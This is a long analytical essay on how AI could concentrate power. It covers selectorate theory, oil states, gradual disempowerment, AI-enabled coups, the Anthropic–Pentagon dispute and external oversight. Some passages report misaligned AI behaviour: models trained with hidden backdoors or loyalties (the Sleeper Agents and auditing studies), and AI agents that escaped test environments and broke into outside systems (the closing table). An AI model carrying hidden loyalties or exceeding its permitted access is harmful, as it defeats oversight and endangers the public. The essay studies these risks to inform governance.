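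Real leaders mix the two. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Bates on African governments that bought all their farmers' crops, usually below the world price. These governments then gave cheap loans, seed and fertiliser to farmers they chose. A higher price would have helped every farmer, but the subsidies let governments reward their supporters.

The theory also explains why supporters stay loyal. It uses the term selectorate for everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, such as the members of a ruling party. Someone who helps a challenger take power can't be sure of a place in the new coalition, because the challenger can later replace them with anyone else in the selectorate. In the model, a defector's chance of a place equals the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate.

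A simplified calculation shows how much this helps the ruler. Suppose the coalition has 10 members, who care equally about this year and next, and the ruler pays each of them *g* a year. A challenger who splits the whole budget of 100 among 10 members can offer each at most 10 this year. Next year the challenger will also pay *g*, but only to people who keep their place. If the selectorate has 20 members, a defector has a 1 in 2 chance of keeping it. Staying loyal is worth 2*g* and defecting is worth 10 + *g*/2, so the ruler must pay each member about 6.7 a year and can keep about 33. If the selectorate has 1,000 members, the chance falls to 1 in 100, so the ruler can pay each member about 5 and keep almost half the budget. A dictator may therefore benefit from a huge party whose members all hope for promotion.

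The evidence for the theory is mixed. *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith) compares Tanzanian districts in which the president needed coalitions of different sizes. Districts with small coalitions got more maize vouchers and road construction, while those with large ones got better access to health care and more homes with electricity. Whether roads are private goods is debatable, though, since anybody can drive on them. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita) finds that the longer a leader stays in power, the more public goods and freedoms decline and the larger the share of private rewards in what the government provides.

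Critics found a flaw in how some early cross-country tests of the theory handled control variables. The theory's creators accepted this but maintained that coalition size still predicts what governments provide. Coalition size is also hard to measure in a dictatorship. China and Vietnam changed their economic policies dramatically, but the standard estimates of their coalitions did not change to match.

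If the theory is roughly right, AI could change how a government behaves even if its constitution stays the same. Suppose a ruler needs 100 commanders, tax collectors and police chiefs, and AI then lets 10 people do all their work. The ruler can now stay in power by paying those 10, and has little reason to spend money on public services such as clean water. *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire, 2026) likewise warns that an AI boom could create a class of compliant elites and strengthen authoritarian leaders. A small group might also use AI to seize power, but this example concerns a ruler who already holds it.

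### When revenue stops coming from workers

A ruler with a tiny coalition may still build schools if they bring in at least as much revenue as they cost. Suppose that spending 5 on education raises workers' productivity, and with it the government's revenue from their labour, by 10%.

| Revenue from labour | Other revenue | Extra revenue from education | Gain or loss after spending 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
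| 80 | 20 | 8 | +3 |
| 10 | 90 | 1 | −4 |
| 80 | 720 | 8 | +3 |

In the first row, labour provides 80 of the government's 100 in revenue, so even a selfish ruler would pay for the schools. In the second, labour provides only 10, and the government loses money on the schools. It breaks even on them when labour provides 50.

In the last row, labour again provides only a tenth of total revenue, but schools are as profitable as in the first row because workers still bring in 80. The financial case for educating workers depends on how much revenue their labour brings in, rather than on its share of the total. If AI makes a country richer without making its workers less productive, the government still has a financial reason to educate them. It loses that reason if AI does their jobs and their wages collapse.

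Even so, a large new source of revenue can make a ruler less willing to fund schools, even if wages do not fall. A ruler may fear that educated citizens will demand a say in government. Giving up a gain of 3 from schools to prevent this is a bigger sacrifice for a ruler with a revenue of 100 than for one with a revenue of 800. The government may also have more profitable uses for the money. If it can afford only one project, and spending 5 on data centres would bring in 15, it will fund the data centres instead of the schools.

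### The evidence from oil states

Oil provides the closest real test, because it gives some governments a large income that hardly depends on their people's work. In a 2001 study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found that those that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he adjusted for income and several other differences. He suggested that their governments could keep taxes low and spend freely, which reduced the demand for representation, and that they could afford more police and soldiers. Oil wealth also may not move people into the kinds of jobs and education that often go with democracy.

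Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding in 2011. Comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark shows little about the effect of oil, because the two countries differed greatly before either found it. Haber and Menaldo therefore tracked individual countries from 1800 to 2006 to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found that countries generally did not, and some results weakly suggested that they became more democratic.

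In 2014 Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that oil should not be expected to hinder democracy during much of this long period, because until the 1970s foreign companies controlled the oil in many countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then took over the industry. When Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil did hinder democracy from about 1980 onwards. Their explanation is reasonable, since oil can't free a ruler from relying on taxpayers if someone else keeps the money. But the evidence for it covers only a few decades, in which much else changed too.

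Oil money probably helps dictators stay in power, but there is much less evidence that it brings down established democracies. A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

Dictators with similar oil wealth can also treat their people very differently. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand live births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers such as Oman's built welfare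 states because they faced a credible threat of revolt.

Norway is the most encouraging case. Oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue, and the country has saved much of the money in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But when Norway found oil, it already had honest officials, a critical press and decades of stable democracy. Its experience shows that good institutions can survive a windfall, but not that a country can build them after one.

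Norway is also an incomplete test of what AI might do. Oil did not replace Norway's teachers, soldiers or tax inspectors, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax. Norwegians therefore kept most of their bargaining power when the oil money arrived.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen if AI replaced people throughout society. They call the result gradual disempowerment, and their argument has six steps:

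1. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They act deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a product, and the systems also need their work and thought.
3. If AI does more of that work and thinking, people will have less influence of both kinds.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
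5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread. A company that grows rich by replacing its staff can lobby against rules that would protect them.
6. If several systems drift away from people's interests together, people could lose control of their future, perhaps permanently, and might eventually be unable to meet their basic needs.

This can happen without any AI system rebelling, through decisions that may each be sensible for the organisation that makes them. A firm replaces its accountants with AI because its competitors have done so, and an army automates because it fears a foreign army that already has.

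Kulveit and colleagues focus on taxes, security and law. A state that taxes AI companies has less need for a productive population. One that automates its police and army needs fewer people who might refuse an order, and it can use AI surveillance to break up protests before they grow. If AI also drafts and interprets the law, citizens may struggle to understand the rules they live under.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than they are now, with less crime and better public services, but have little say in what happens. In the absolute form, they struggle to afford food or land because AI systems can use the same resources more profitably.

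Drago and Laine make a narrower argument about incentives. They claim that powerful organisations, such as states and corporations, invest in ordinary people for two reasons: people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. AI that can do everyone's job would remove the first reason and weaken the second. They call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" of countries that stay poor despite valuable oil or minerals. They expect it to be worse than the resource curse, because oil runs out and extracting it still takes some workers. A later essay in The Intelligence Curse describes it as a breakdown of the social contract under which people serve the market and the market serves them.

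Carvalho (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. He argues that industrial countries built welfare states partly to prevent revolution, and that elites who no longer need workers would have reason to undo reforms such as public education. They would also have no reason to support a basic income for people whom AI had replaced. He presents this as a tail risk, unlikely but bad enough to deserve attention, whereas Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to happen by default.

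The opening claim, that governments serve people fairly well today, is hard to test. Enns found, for example, that the best-known American data can't show whether policy responds to middle earners and the poor. But the argument requires only that people have some influence they could lose, as in Oman.

### Jobs so far

The argument depends heavily on AI replacing workers rather than helping them. In August 2026, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported no widespread displacement, but they found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Such a gap would be the expected first sign of firms using AI for the simple tasks they used to give beginners, but it could also have other causes, such as technology firms having hired too many people a few years earlier.

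Many firms still don't use AI. The share of American firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). Firms that adopt AI may also gain less from it than their staff's activity suggests. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. People still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade someone to use it.

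Governments therefore still depend on human work about as much as they did five years ago. That is weak evidence about the next ten years, because AI systems' abilities, as METR measures them, have grown much faster than firms' use of AI. Employment figures would also be slow to show a change that begins with firms not replacing staff who leave.

The argument doesn't require mass unemployment either. Carvalho quotes the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who expected in 2023 that AI would lower many people's wages but not eliminate work. If everyone kept their job but wages fell by half, a government that taxed wages at a flat rate would lose half its revenue from that tax. It would also gain less from every pound it spent on training.

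Expecting AI to replace people can do some of the damage before AI is capable enough to do so. Kulveit and colleagues point out that students have less reason to learn a skill, and firms less reason to teach it, if they think AI will soon make it worthless. Carvalho suggests that human productivity could collapse as people stop investing in skills. So far this is speculation, and people could also respond in the opposite way, since a worker who fears losing a routine job may retrain for one that is harder to automate.

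### Votes and rights without economic leverage

Elections give governments a reason to look after people whose work they don't need. Most pensioners have stopped working, few could serve in the army, and educating them would bring in little revenue. Yet pensions are among the largest items in most rich democracies' budgets. Politicians are wary of cutting them because pensioners vote in large numbers, and a pensioner's vote counts as much as a surgeon's.

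This is good evidence that votes can protect people without economic leverage. But pensioners live among workers, who love their parents and expect to grow old themselves. The state also needs other people's cooperation, so a leader who cancelled an election would still have to deal with angry taxpayers and reluctant soldiers. If AI replaced nearly everyone's work, the state would need less of that cooperation, and both pensioners and workers would be less protected.

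The disagreement is therefore largely about what makes a government obey an election result or a court order. Courts have no armies to enforce their rulings. Officials usually comply because they believe in the law, and because a leader who ignored it would need the help of many people who might refuse. The Korean commanders had the choice to refuse in 2024. An automated force would have obeyed whoever controlled it unless its developers had built it to refuse unlawful orders, in which case lawmakers would have depended on the developers' foresight.

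Belief in the law could still keep governments serving their people for a long time. People who grow up in a democracy do not usually consider abolishing it, and a politician who proposed ending elections would lose the next one. Votes and rights are therefore likely to last longer in an established democracy than financial incentives alone would suggest. Drago and Laine consider democracy a likely precondition for avoiding the intelligence curse. Dictatorships are a greater concern, because their people have few formal protections and rely more on being useful or dangerous to the ruler.

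Rights can also lose some of their value without being repealed. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still vote on legislation but rely on AI to draft it, advise on it and explain what it means. This is a risk, although few voters can follow a modern tax code already. AI could also help people understand the law. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer, for example, might use it to understand an eviction notice and write a reply.

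### Who owns the capital

People can do without wages if they own enough of the machines. If every household held an equal share of the AI industry, losing work to AI would be like retiring early on a good pension. But ownership is very unequal. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own most of the stock.

As a rough illustration, suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to labour and 40 to the owners of capital. The bottom 90% of households earn 60% of the wages and own 10% of the capital, so they receive 36 + 4 = 40. If AI reduces labour's share to 10 and raises capital's to 90, they receive 6 + 9 = 15.

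Whether they are poorer depends on how much the economy grows. If output triples to 300, their 15% share is worth 45, slightly more than the 40 they had before. This would be relative disempowerment, since they could buy a little more but a much smaller share of the economy would serve them. If output only doubles, they have 30 and are worse off in absolute terms too.

Wider ownership would help, as would taxes and transfers that share the gains, but both rely on the state. A share in an AI company is a legal claim, worth something only if courts will enforce it for people with little power. Kulveit and colleagues add that if a government becomes the main distributor of AI wealth, its citizens come to depend on it as it stops needing them. They describe this as shifting the burden, because people who have lost their economic power must trust the state to make up for it.

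The objection is serious, but it applies more to some arrangements than others. A monthly payment that parliament can quickly cancel gives people little security. Shares they already own are harder to take away, because the government would have to confiscate them openly from millions of people. Wealthy shareholders would probably object too, because a government that seized small holdings might seize large ones next.

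### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, argues that these gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens disempowerment but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protests, strikes and new laws. He also objects that they do not specify the social mechanisms involved. For example, they say little about how workers who lose their jobs would interpret the loss, whom they would blame, or when they would organise.

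Workers have resisted automation before. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on studios' use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He also expects people whose income depends on AI, such as the staff of AI companies and their suppliers, to oppose them, which could lead to open conflict between the two camps. He calls such a rupture a "social singularity", and thinks that people's expectations of very advanced AI could cause it before the technology arrives.

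Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence governments and culture as an example of economic power spreading harm from one system to another. But tobacco is also evidence that societies can correct such harm. The public eventually fought back with lawsuits, taxes and smoking bans, and the share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 12% in 2022. The correction took decades, and millions of people died in the meantime.

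Jedlička's critique makes it seem unlikely that people would lose power without resisting, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The Luddites lost, partly because the government sent thousands of soldiers against them. The Hollywood writers had leverage because studios still needed their scripts. A strike by people whose work AI could do equally well would cost their employer almost nothing, so workers have the most leverage before AI can replace them. Jedlička's argument is stronger if people see the danger coming and act early, as he expects.

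He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has strong traditions of workers' rights and social security, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over China's economy, and the United States leaves much more to private companies. These places are likely to adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways, so some could learn from others' mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition pushes them all in the same direction, because a country that keeps people in charge of its army or factories may fall behind one that doesn't. The strength of that pressure depends on how much a country loses by keeping people involved. A rich democracy can afford human oversight that makes a factory 2% less productive, but its voters may not be willing to pay for oversight that halves output.

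## Control of advanced AI by a few people

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers misaligned institutions much less dangerous than misaligned AI. He thinks institutions tend to be weak when their interests conflict with those their constituents share. For example, a government that wanted to poison its own reservoirs would have to order engineers who drink the water to do it.

Rulers and executives need many people, each of whom can refuse, resign or report what is going on. In August 1991, hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted the Alpha Group, an elite KGB unit, to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. At Theranos, a company whose blood-testing machines did not work, two junior employees, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, took what they knew to regulators and a reporter.

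Refusal often delays an order without stopping it. In October 1973, President Nixon wanted to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than do it, but the next official in line, Robert Bork, fired the prosecutor the same evening. Still, the two departures showed the public that something was badly wrong, and the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

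The tendency Christiano describes has terrible exceptions. During China's Great Leap Forward, officials kept collecting grain while tens of millions of people starved. Nearly everyone had an interest in stopping, but anyone who objected alone risked prison or death. Shared interests restrain an institution only if people know that others agree with them and can act without too much risk. Staff can also use their power to protect a leader from oversight, as OpenAI's employees did when they threatened to leave unless Sam Altman returned.

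### When a plan needs fewer people

Suppose an official wants to cancel an election illegally, and each person who has to help has a 2% chance of exposing the plan, independently of the others.

| People needed | Chance that at least one exposes it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 300 | 99.8% |

Real plotters choose helpers they trust, which lowers these figures, though one person who speaks out may encourage others to do the same. Either way, the number of helpers a plot needs makes a large difference, as it does in selectorate theory.

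AI has already reduced the number of people needed for some skilled work. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), the consulting firm Booz Allen reported that one analyst used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to review eight working computer systems in 12 days. The firm had previously needed a larger team and several months for a review of that size. Finding security flaws is useful, but a similar reduction in staff at an office that monitors political dissidents would leave fewer people who might object.

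A hundred copies of an AI model are also a poor substitute for a hundred people with independent consciences. The copies have the same training, so if one follows an illegal order, the others probably will too. But if a developer trains the model to refuse such orders reliably, every copy may refuse, even in jobs where a frightened clerk would have complied. A few people's decisions about training could therefore replace thousands of separate decisions about whether to obey.

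### Three routes to a coup

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to seize power in an established democracy, and identifies three risk factors.

One risk is AI that is loyal to an individual leader. Soldiers and civil servants usually owe their loyalty to a constitution or a state, and some will refuse orders that violate it. If a president or general replaced them with AI systems that obeyed only that leader, the leader would no longer need people's cooperation to carry out such orders.

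A second risk is hidden loyalty. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a system to serve their own interests while it worked normally for customers. Governments and armies might come to rely on the system before anyone noticed. This could give power to an executive or engineer who holds no public office.

Experiments give some evidence that a model can conceal such training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the team that could only talk to the model failed.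 A lasting loyalty to one person would be harder to build than either of these, because the model would have to apply it sensibly in thousands of new situations. But a government that buys a model and tests it only by asking questions could easily miss such a loyalty.

The third risk factor is exclusive access. If a few executives or officials had far more capable systems than everyone else, they could use the advantage in planning, persuasion or cyber operations to gain more power, even if the systems had no special loyalty to them.

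The argument depends on four assumptions. AI must be able to do most of the work of the people whose cooperation a coup now requires, including physical work such as guarding a building. It must obey the plotters reliably. Rivals must lack systems that could stop the plotters, and safeguards must fail. If each assumption had an even chance of holding and they were independent, all four would hold one time in sixteen. They are not independent, though, because very rapid progress in AI could make several of them more likely at once.

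Armies may be slow to hand over control to AI. Military equipment often takes a decade or more to buy, and a ruler whose army is only half automated still needs the human soldiers to obey. A plotter who wanted loyal AI would also need a developer's engineers to build it, so the power to refuse would shift from soldiers to those engineers. That offers some protection, but there are far fewer engineers than soldiers, and Anthropic's models already write most of the company's code.

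Plotters might also hesitate because they couldn't be sure the AI would hand power to them. One commenter on Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's work accepts that a successful AI-enabled coup would be evidence that alignment had worked, since the AI would have given power to the person who asked for it. But they expect coup attempts to make a takeover by misaligned AI easier, because plotters would have to trust their AI systems with enormous power and couldn't easily use other people to supervise those systems. So although unreliable AI may deter cautious plotters, it may also make reckless ones more dangerous to everybody.

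### Whether control is concentrating

The computing needed for the most advanced AI belongs to very few companies. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned 77% more capital spending than the year before. The largest AI data centre in operation was Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026). That is roughly the average electricity use of 800,000 American homes. A university or a small country can't realistically compete at this scale.

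AI companies also restrict access to some of their models' most powerful abilities. According to unwire.hk, Anthropic began offering Claude Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's cloud service for the US government in December 2026, but only to public-sector security teams that pass its verification programme. Axios reported in September that OpenAI would limit the full cyber abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers. These limits make it harder for criminals to use the models, but they also let two private companies decide who gets unusually powerful tools.

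No developer has held a clear lead for long, however. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 on an index of AI ability that the company Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. By the end of the month, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 on the index for its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro. That model has open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that determine its behaviour and run it without the company's permission. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that such models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average (*Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average*).

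These comparisons probably understate the advantage of people inside the companies, who can use models before the public can, as with Mythos. Releasing a model's weights also doesn't give people the chips to run it. If a company can run a million copies of a model and a newspaper can run a hundred, the company has far more power even though both have the same model.

A lead of a few months could also become more valuable if AI greatly speeds up its own development. If AI abilities double every four months, a developer three months ahead has systems about 1.7 times as capable as its rival's. If abilities double every month, the same lead makes its systems eight times as capable. This is only an illustration, since no single number measures "capability".

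For now, a handful of companies control most of the leading systems, and a few people control some of those companies. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for example, control Alphabet. But no one group seems to have the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. Competition gives less protection against a leader who already commands an army. Such a leader needs only one supplier willing to provide obedient systems, and those systems don't have to be better than everyone else's.

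### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested what happens when an AI supplier refuses the government. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

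In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, given how serious a mistake could be, and that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to accept by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflicted, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.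 Hegseth then announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company, even on unrelated work.

#### The case for each side

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces act, "not unelected tech executives". This is a strong point in a democracy, where voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Under Secretary Emil Michael also raised a practical worry, saying Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system the armed forces depend on (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

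Anthropic replied that it recognised the department's authority over military decisions and offered to help the department move to another supplier. The court found that the limits on use were purely contractual. Anthropic also had little practical control, because it could not see the department's prompts or alter or shut down a model after deployment.

Limiting AI to lawful uses is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Where the law has not caught up with AI surveillance, a company that allows every lawful use leaves officials to decide how the technology is used. A company that refuses such uses can give lawmakers time to decide whether to allow them, but it has no right to make that decision for them.

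#### Two designations and two rulings

A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that the department designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to bring two cases. The cases had opposite results.

| | California case | Washington, D.C. case |
|---|---|---|
| Law used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, by two votes to one |
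| Main reasoning | The government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, without a fair process or a sound basis for the designation | The department could reasonably fear that built-in restrictions would make Claude unreliable |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the department could choose another supplier but could not retaliate against Anthropic. She pointed out that Michael had emailed the company on 4 March, the day after its formal designation, to say they were "very close" to an agreement. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) called the ruling a major legal victory for the company.

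The appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under the other law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted the department's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

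The majority's concern resembles the fear of hidden loyalties, since a buyer can't fully inspect a model and has to rely partly on whoever trained it. But Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, and the department could test each new model before using it. By the time of the California ruling, the government had also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully see, which left only its distrust of the company.

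On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

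#### How much a refusal achieved

Anthropic's refusal kept its own models under its chosen limits but did not stop the department from looking elsewhere. By September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's systems by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers, none of which had raised its concerns, so like Nixon, he could go to the next in line. Competition between developers helps prevent any one of them from gaining exclusive access, but it also makes each one easier to replace when it refuses.

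Refusal would be more effective if several suppliers kept the same limits. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though their companies compete with it. In July, OpenAI published principles stating that its defence contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance or the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This suggests the department can accept some limits on these uses, though much could depend on the contracts' exact wording. OpenAI also supports legislation on the most dangerous military uses and says companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

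The government has not been able to give up Anthropic's products entirely either. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos in April, weeks after Trump's order. The Washington ruling lets the department exclude Anthropic's products from defence work but does not ban them from the rest of the government. A company with a sufficiently useful model therefore has some bargaining power even with a powerful customer. Here that power helped a company resist surveillance, but another company could use it to avoid regulation or demand favours.

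### Who should control the strongest systems

Releasing powerful models openly is the most direct answer to exclusive access. If journalists, opposition parties and small countries can run systems nearly as good as the government's, one group has a harder time outmanoeuvring everyone else. Outside researchers can also examine an open model for hidden loyalties more thoroughly than one they can only query. But a developer can't recall a model after people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards.

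Mythos illustrates how serious this could be. Some of the organisations in Anthropic's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026. Anthropic has not published how severe they were or how many the organisations have fixed, and it expects checking the flaws to become a bottleneck. If Anthropic had released the model openly in April, attackers could have used it to search for the same flaws while overworked staff were still repairing them. The case for openness is therefore much stronger when defenders have had time to prepare. A delay of several months between the release of the best restricted model and a comparable open one may provide some of that time, though nobody chose its length for this purpose.

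Another approach is to leave the strongest models with a few developers under close supervision. Inspectors can watch five companies more easily than five thousand, and criminals have fewer places to steal a model from. But the public then depends on the developers' restraint and the inspectors' independence. The same happened with large airliners, a market that two companies dominate. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do many of the safety checks on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Supervising a few developers reduces misuse by outsiders, but it increases the danger that insiders gain exclusive access or capture their inspectors.

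Supporters of public control want governments to own or run the most powerful AI. Executives could then no longer put profit before safety, and an elected legislature could set the limits on use. The danger is that the institution that commands the police and the army would also control the AI. A president who controlled the developer could use its systems without having to pressure a private company to cooperate. Public control is much safer if courts, the legislature and the president each have access to capable systems, and if no single office can change how those systems behave. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty or one developer's decision could not affect them all.

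None of these arrangements determines what the AI does when its controller gives an illegal order. Developers could train it to obey legitimate instructions but refuse to help anyone, including the developer, seize power. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, takes this approach. It explains that people who seize power illegally have usually needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to refuse as some of those others might have.

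This would restore something like the check that automation removes, and it works against a disloyal general as well as a disloyal chief executive. But training is imperfect, and a refusal may achieve little if someone can pass the work to another system. In the experiment on AI consulting teams, the other agents stopped emailing the one that refused. Governments may also object to buying such systems. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports a warning from 17 former officials that developers will be reluctant to add safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation.

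The more serious danger is that AI will overrule people when the AI is wrong. Whoever writes its principles gains a kind of control over everyone who uses it, and a lawful emergency can be hard to tell apart from a seizure of power. A system that mistook a genuine election result for fraud could do great harm if it acted to stop the winner from taking office, but much less if it could only decline to help. Developers can limit the danger by training AI to refuse openly but never to deceive, sabotage or resist being switched off, so that people can still correct it or do the work themselves.

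## Law, audits and outside oversight of AI developers and users

Training AI to refuse illegal orders leaves outsiders dependent on the developer, which decides what its models should refuse and is often the only party able to check whether the training worked. Obedient AI can also be dangerous in the wrong hands. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, Casper compares it to nuclear weapons, which reliably do what their users want, so the remaining danger lies in the institutions that hold them. He wants AI safety researchers to prioritize government capacity, transparency and accountability. One reader replied that society needs people who invent safeguards as well as people who insist that they be used. High-containment laboratories were worth inventing, even though some scientists still study dangerous viruses in laboratories with weaker containment.

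An outside overseer needs five things, which a mine inspector's job illustrates. She needs information, so she has to go down the mine herself instead of relying on the owner's account. She needs the competence to interpret a gas reading. She needs independence, so the owner should not be able to choose, pay or dismiss her. She needs the power to act, for example by closing a shaft. She also needs a duty to report what she finds, because otherwise she could tell only the owner about a danger and let the miners go back down. If she lacks any one of these, the other four may do little good.

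### What the companies reported, and when

In 2026, AI agents from several companies entered outside computer systems without permission, in some cases after getting out of a test environment.

| Systems entered | When | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (OpenAI agents) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
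| The portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system (OpenAI agent) | June | OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September |
| Websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission (OpenAI agents) | Mid-2026 | Transluce, an independent research lab, found the intrusions, and OpenAI confirmed them in September |
| Three organisations (Anthropic models) | From April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July |

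OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers the first case, and Anadolu Agency reported the last in July. Görgen (2026) describes the other two in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*. He adds that OpenAI notified the Australian government through a public mailbox, and days later published a list of incidents that omitted the case.

Görgen accuses the companies of concealing their incidents, but the cases involve two different failures. OpenAI reported the Medicare intrusion late, at least ten days after learning of it, and did not notice the intrusions at the two American agencies. A fine for late reporting might fix the first problem but not the second, which calls for better monitoring or for outsiders who can look for intrusions themselves. Nobody knows how many other intrusions both the companies and outside researchers missed.

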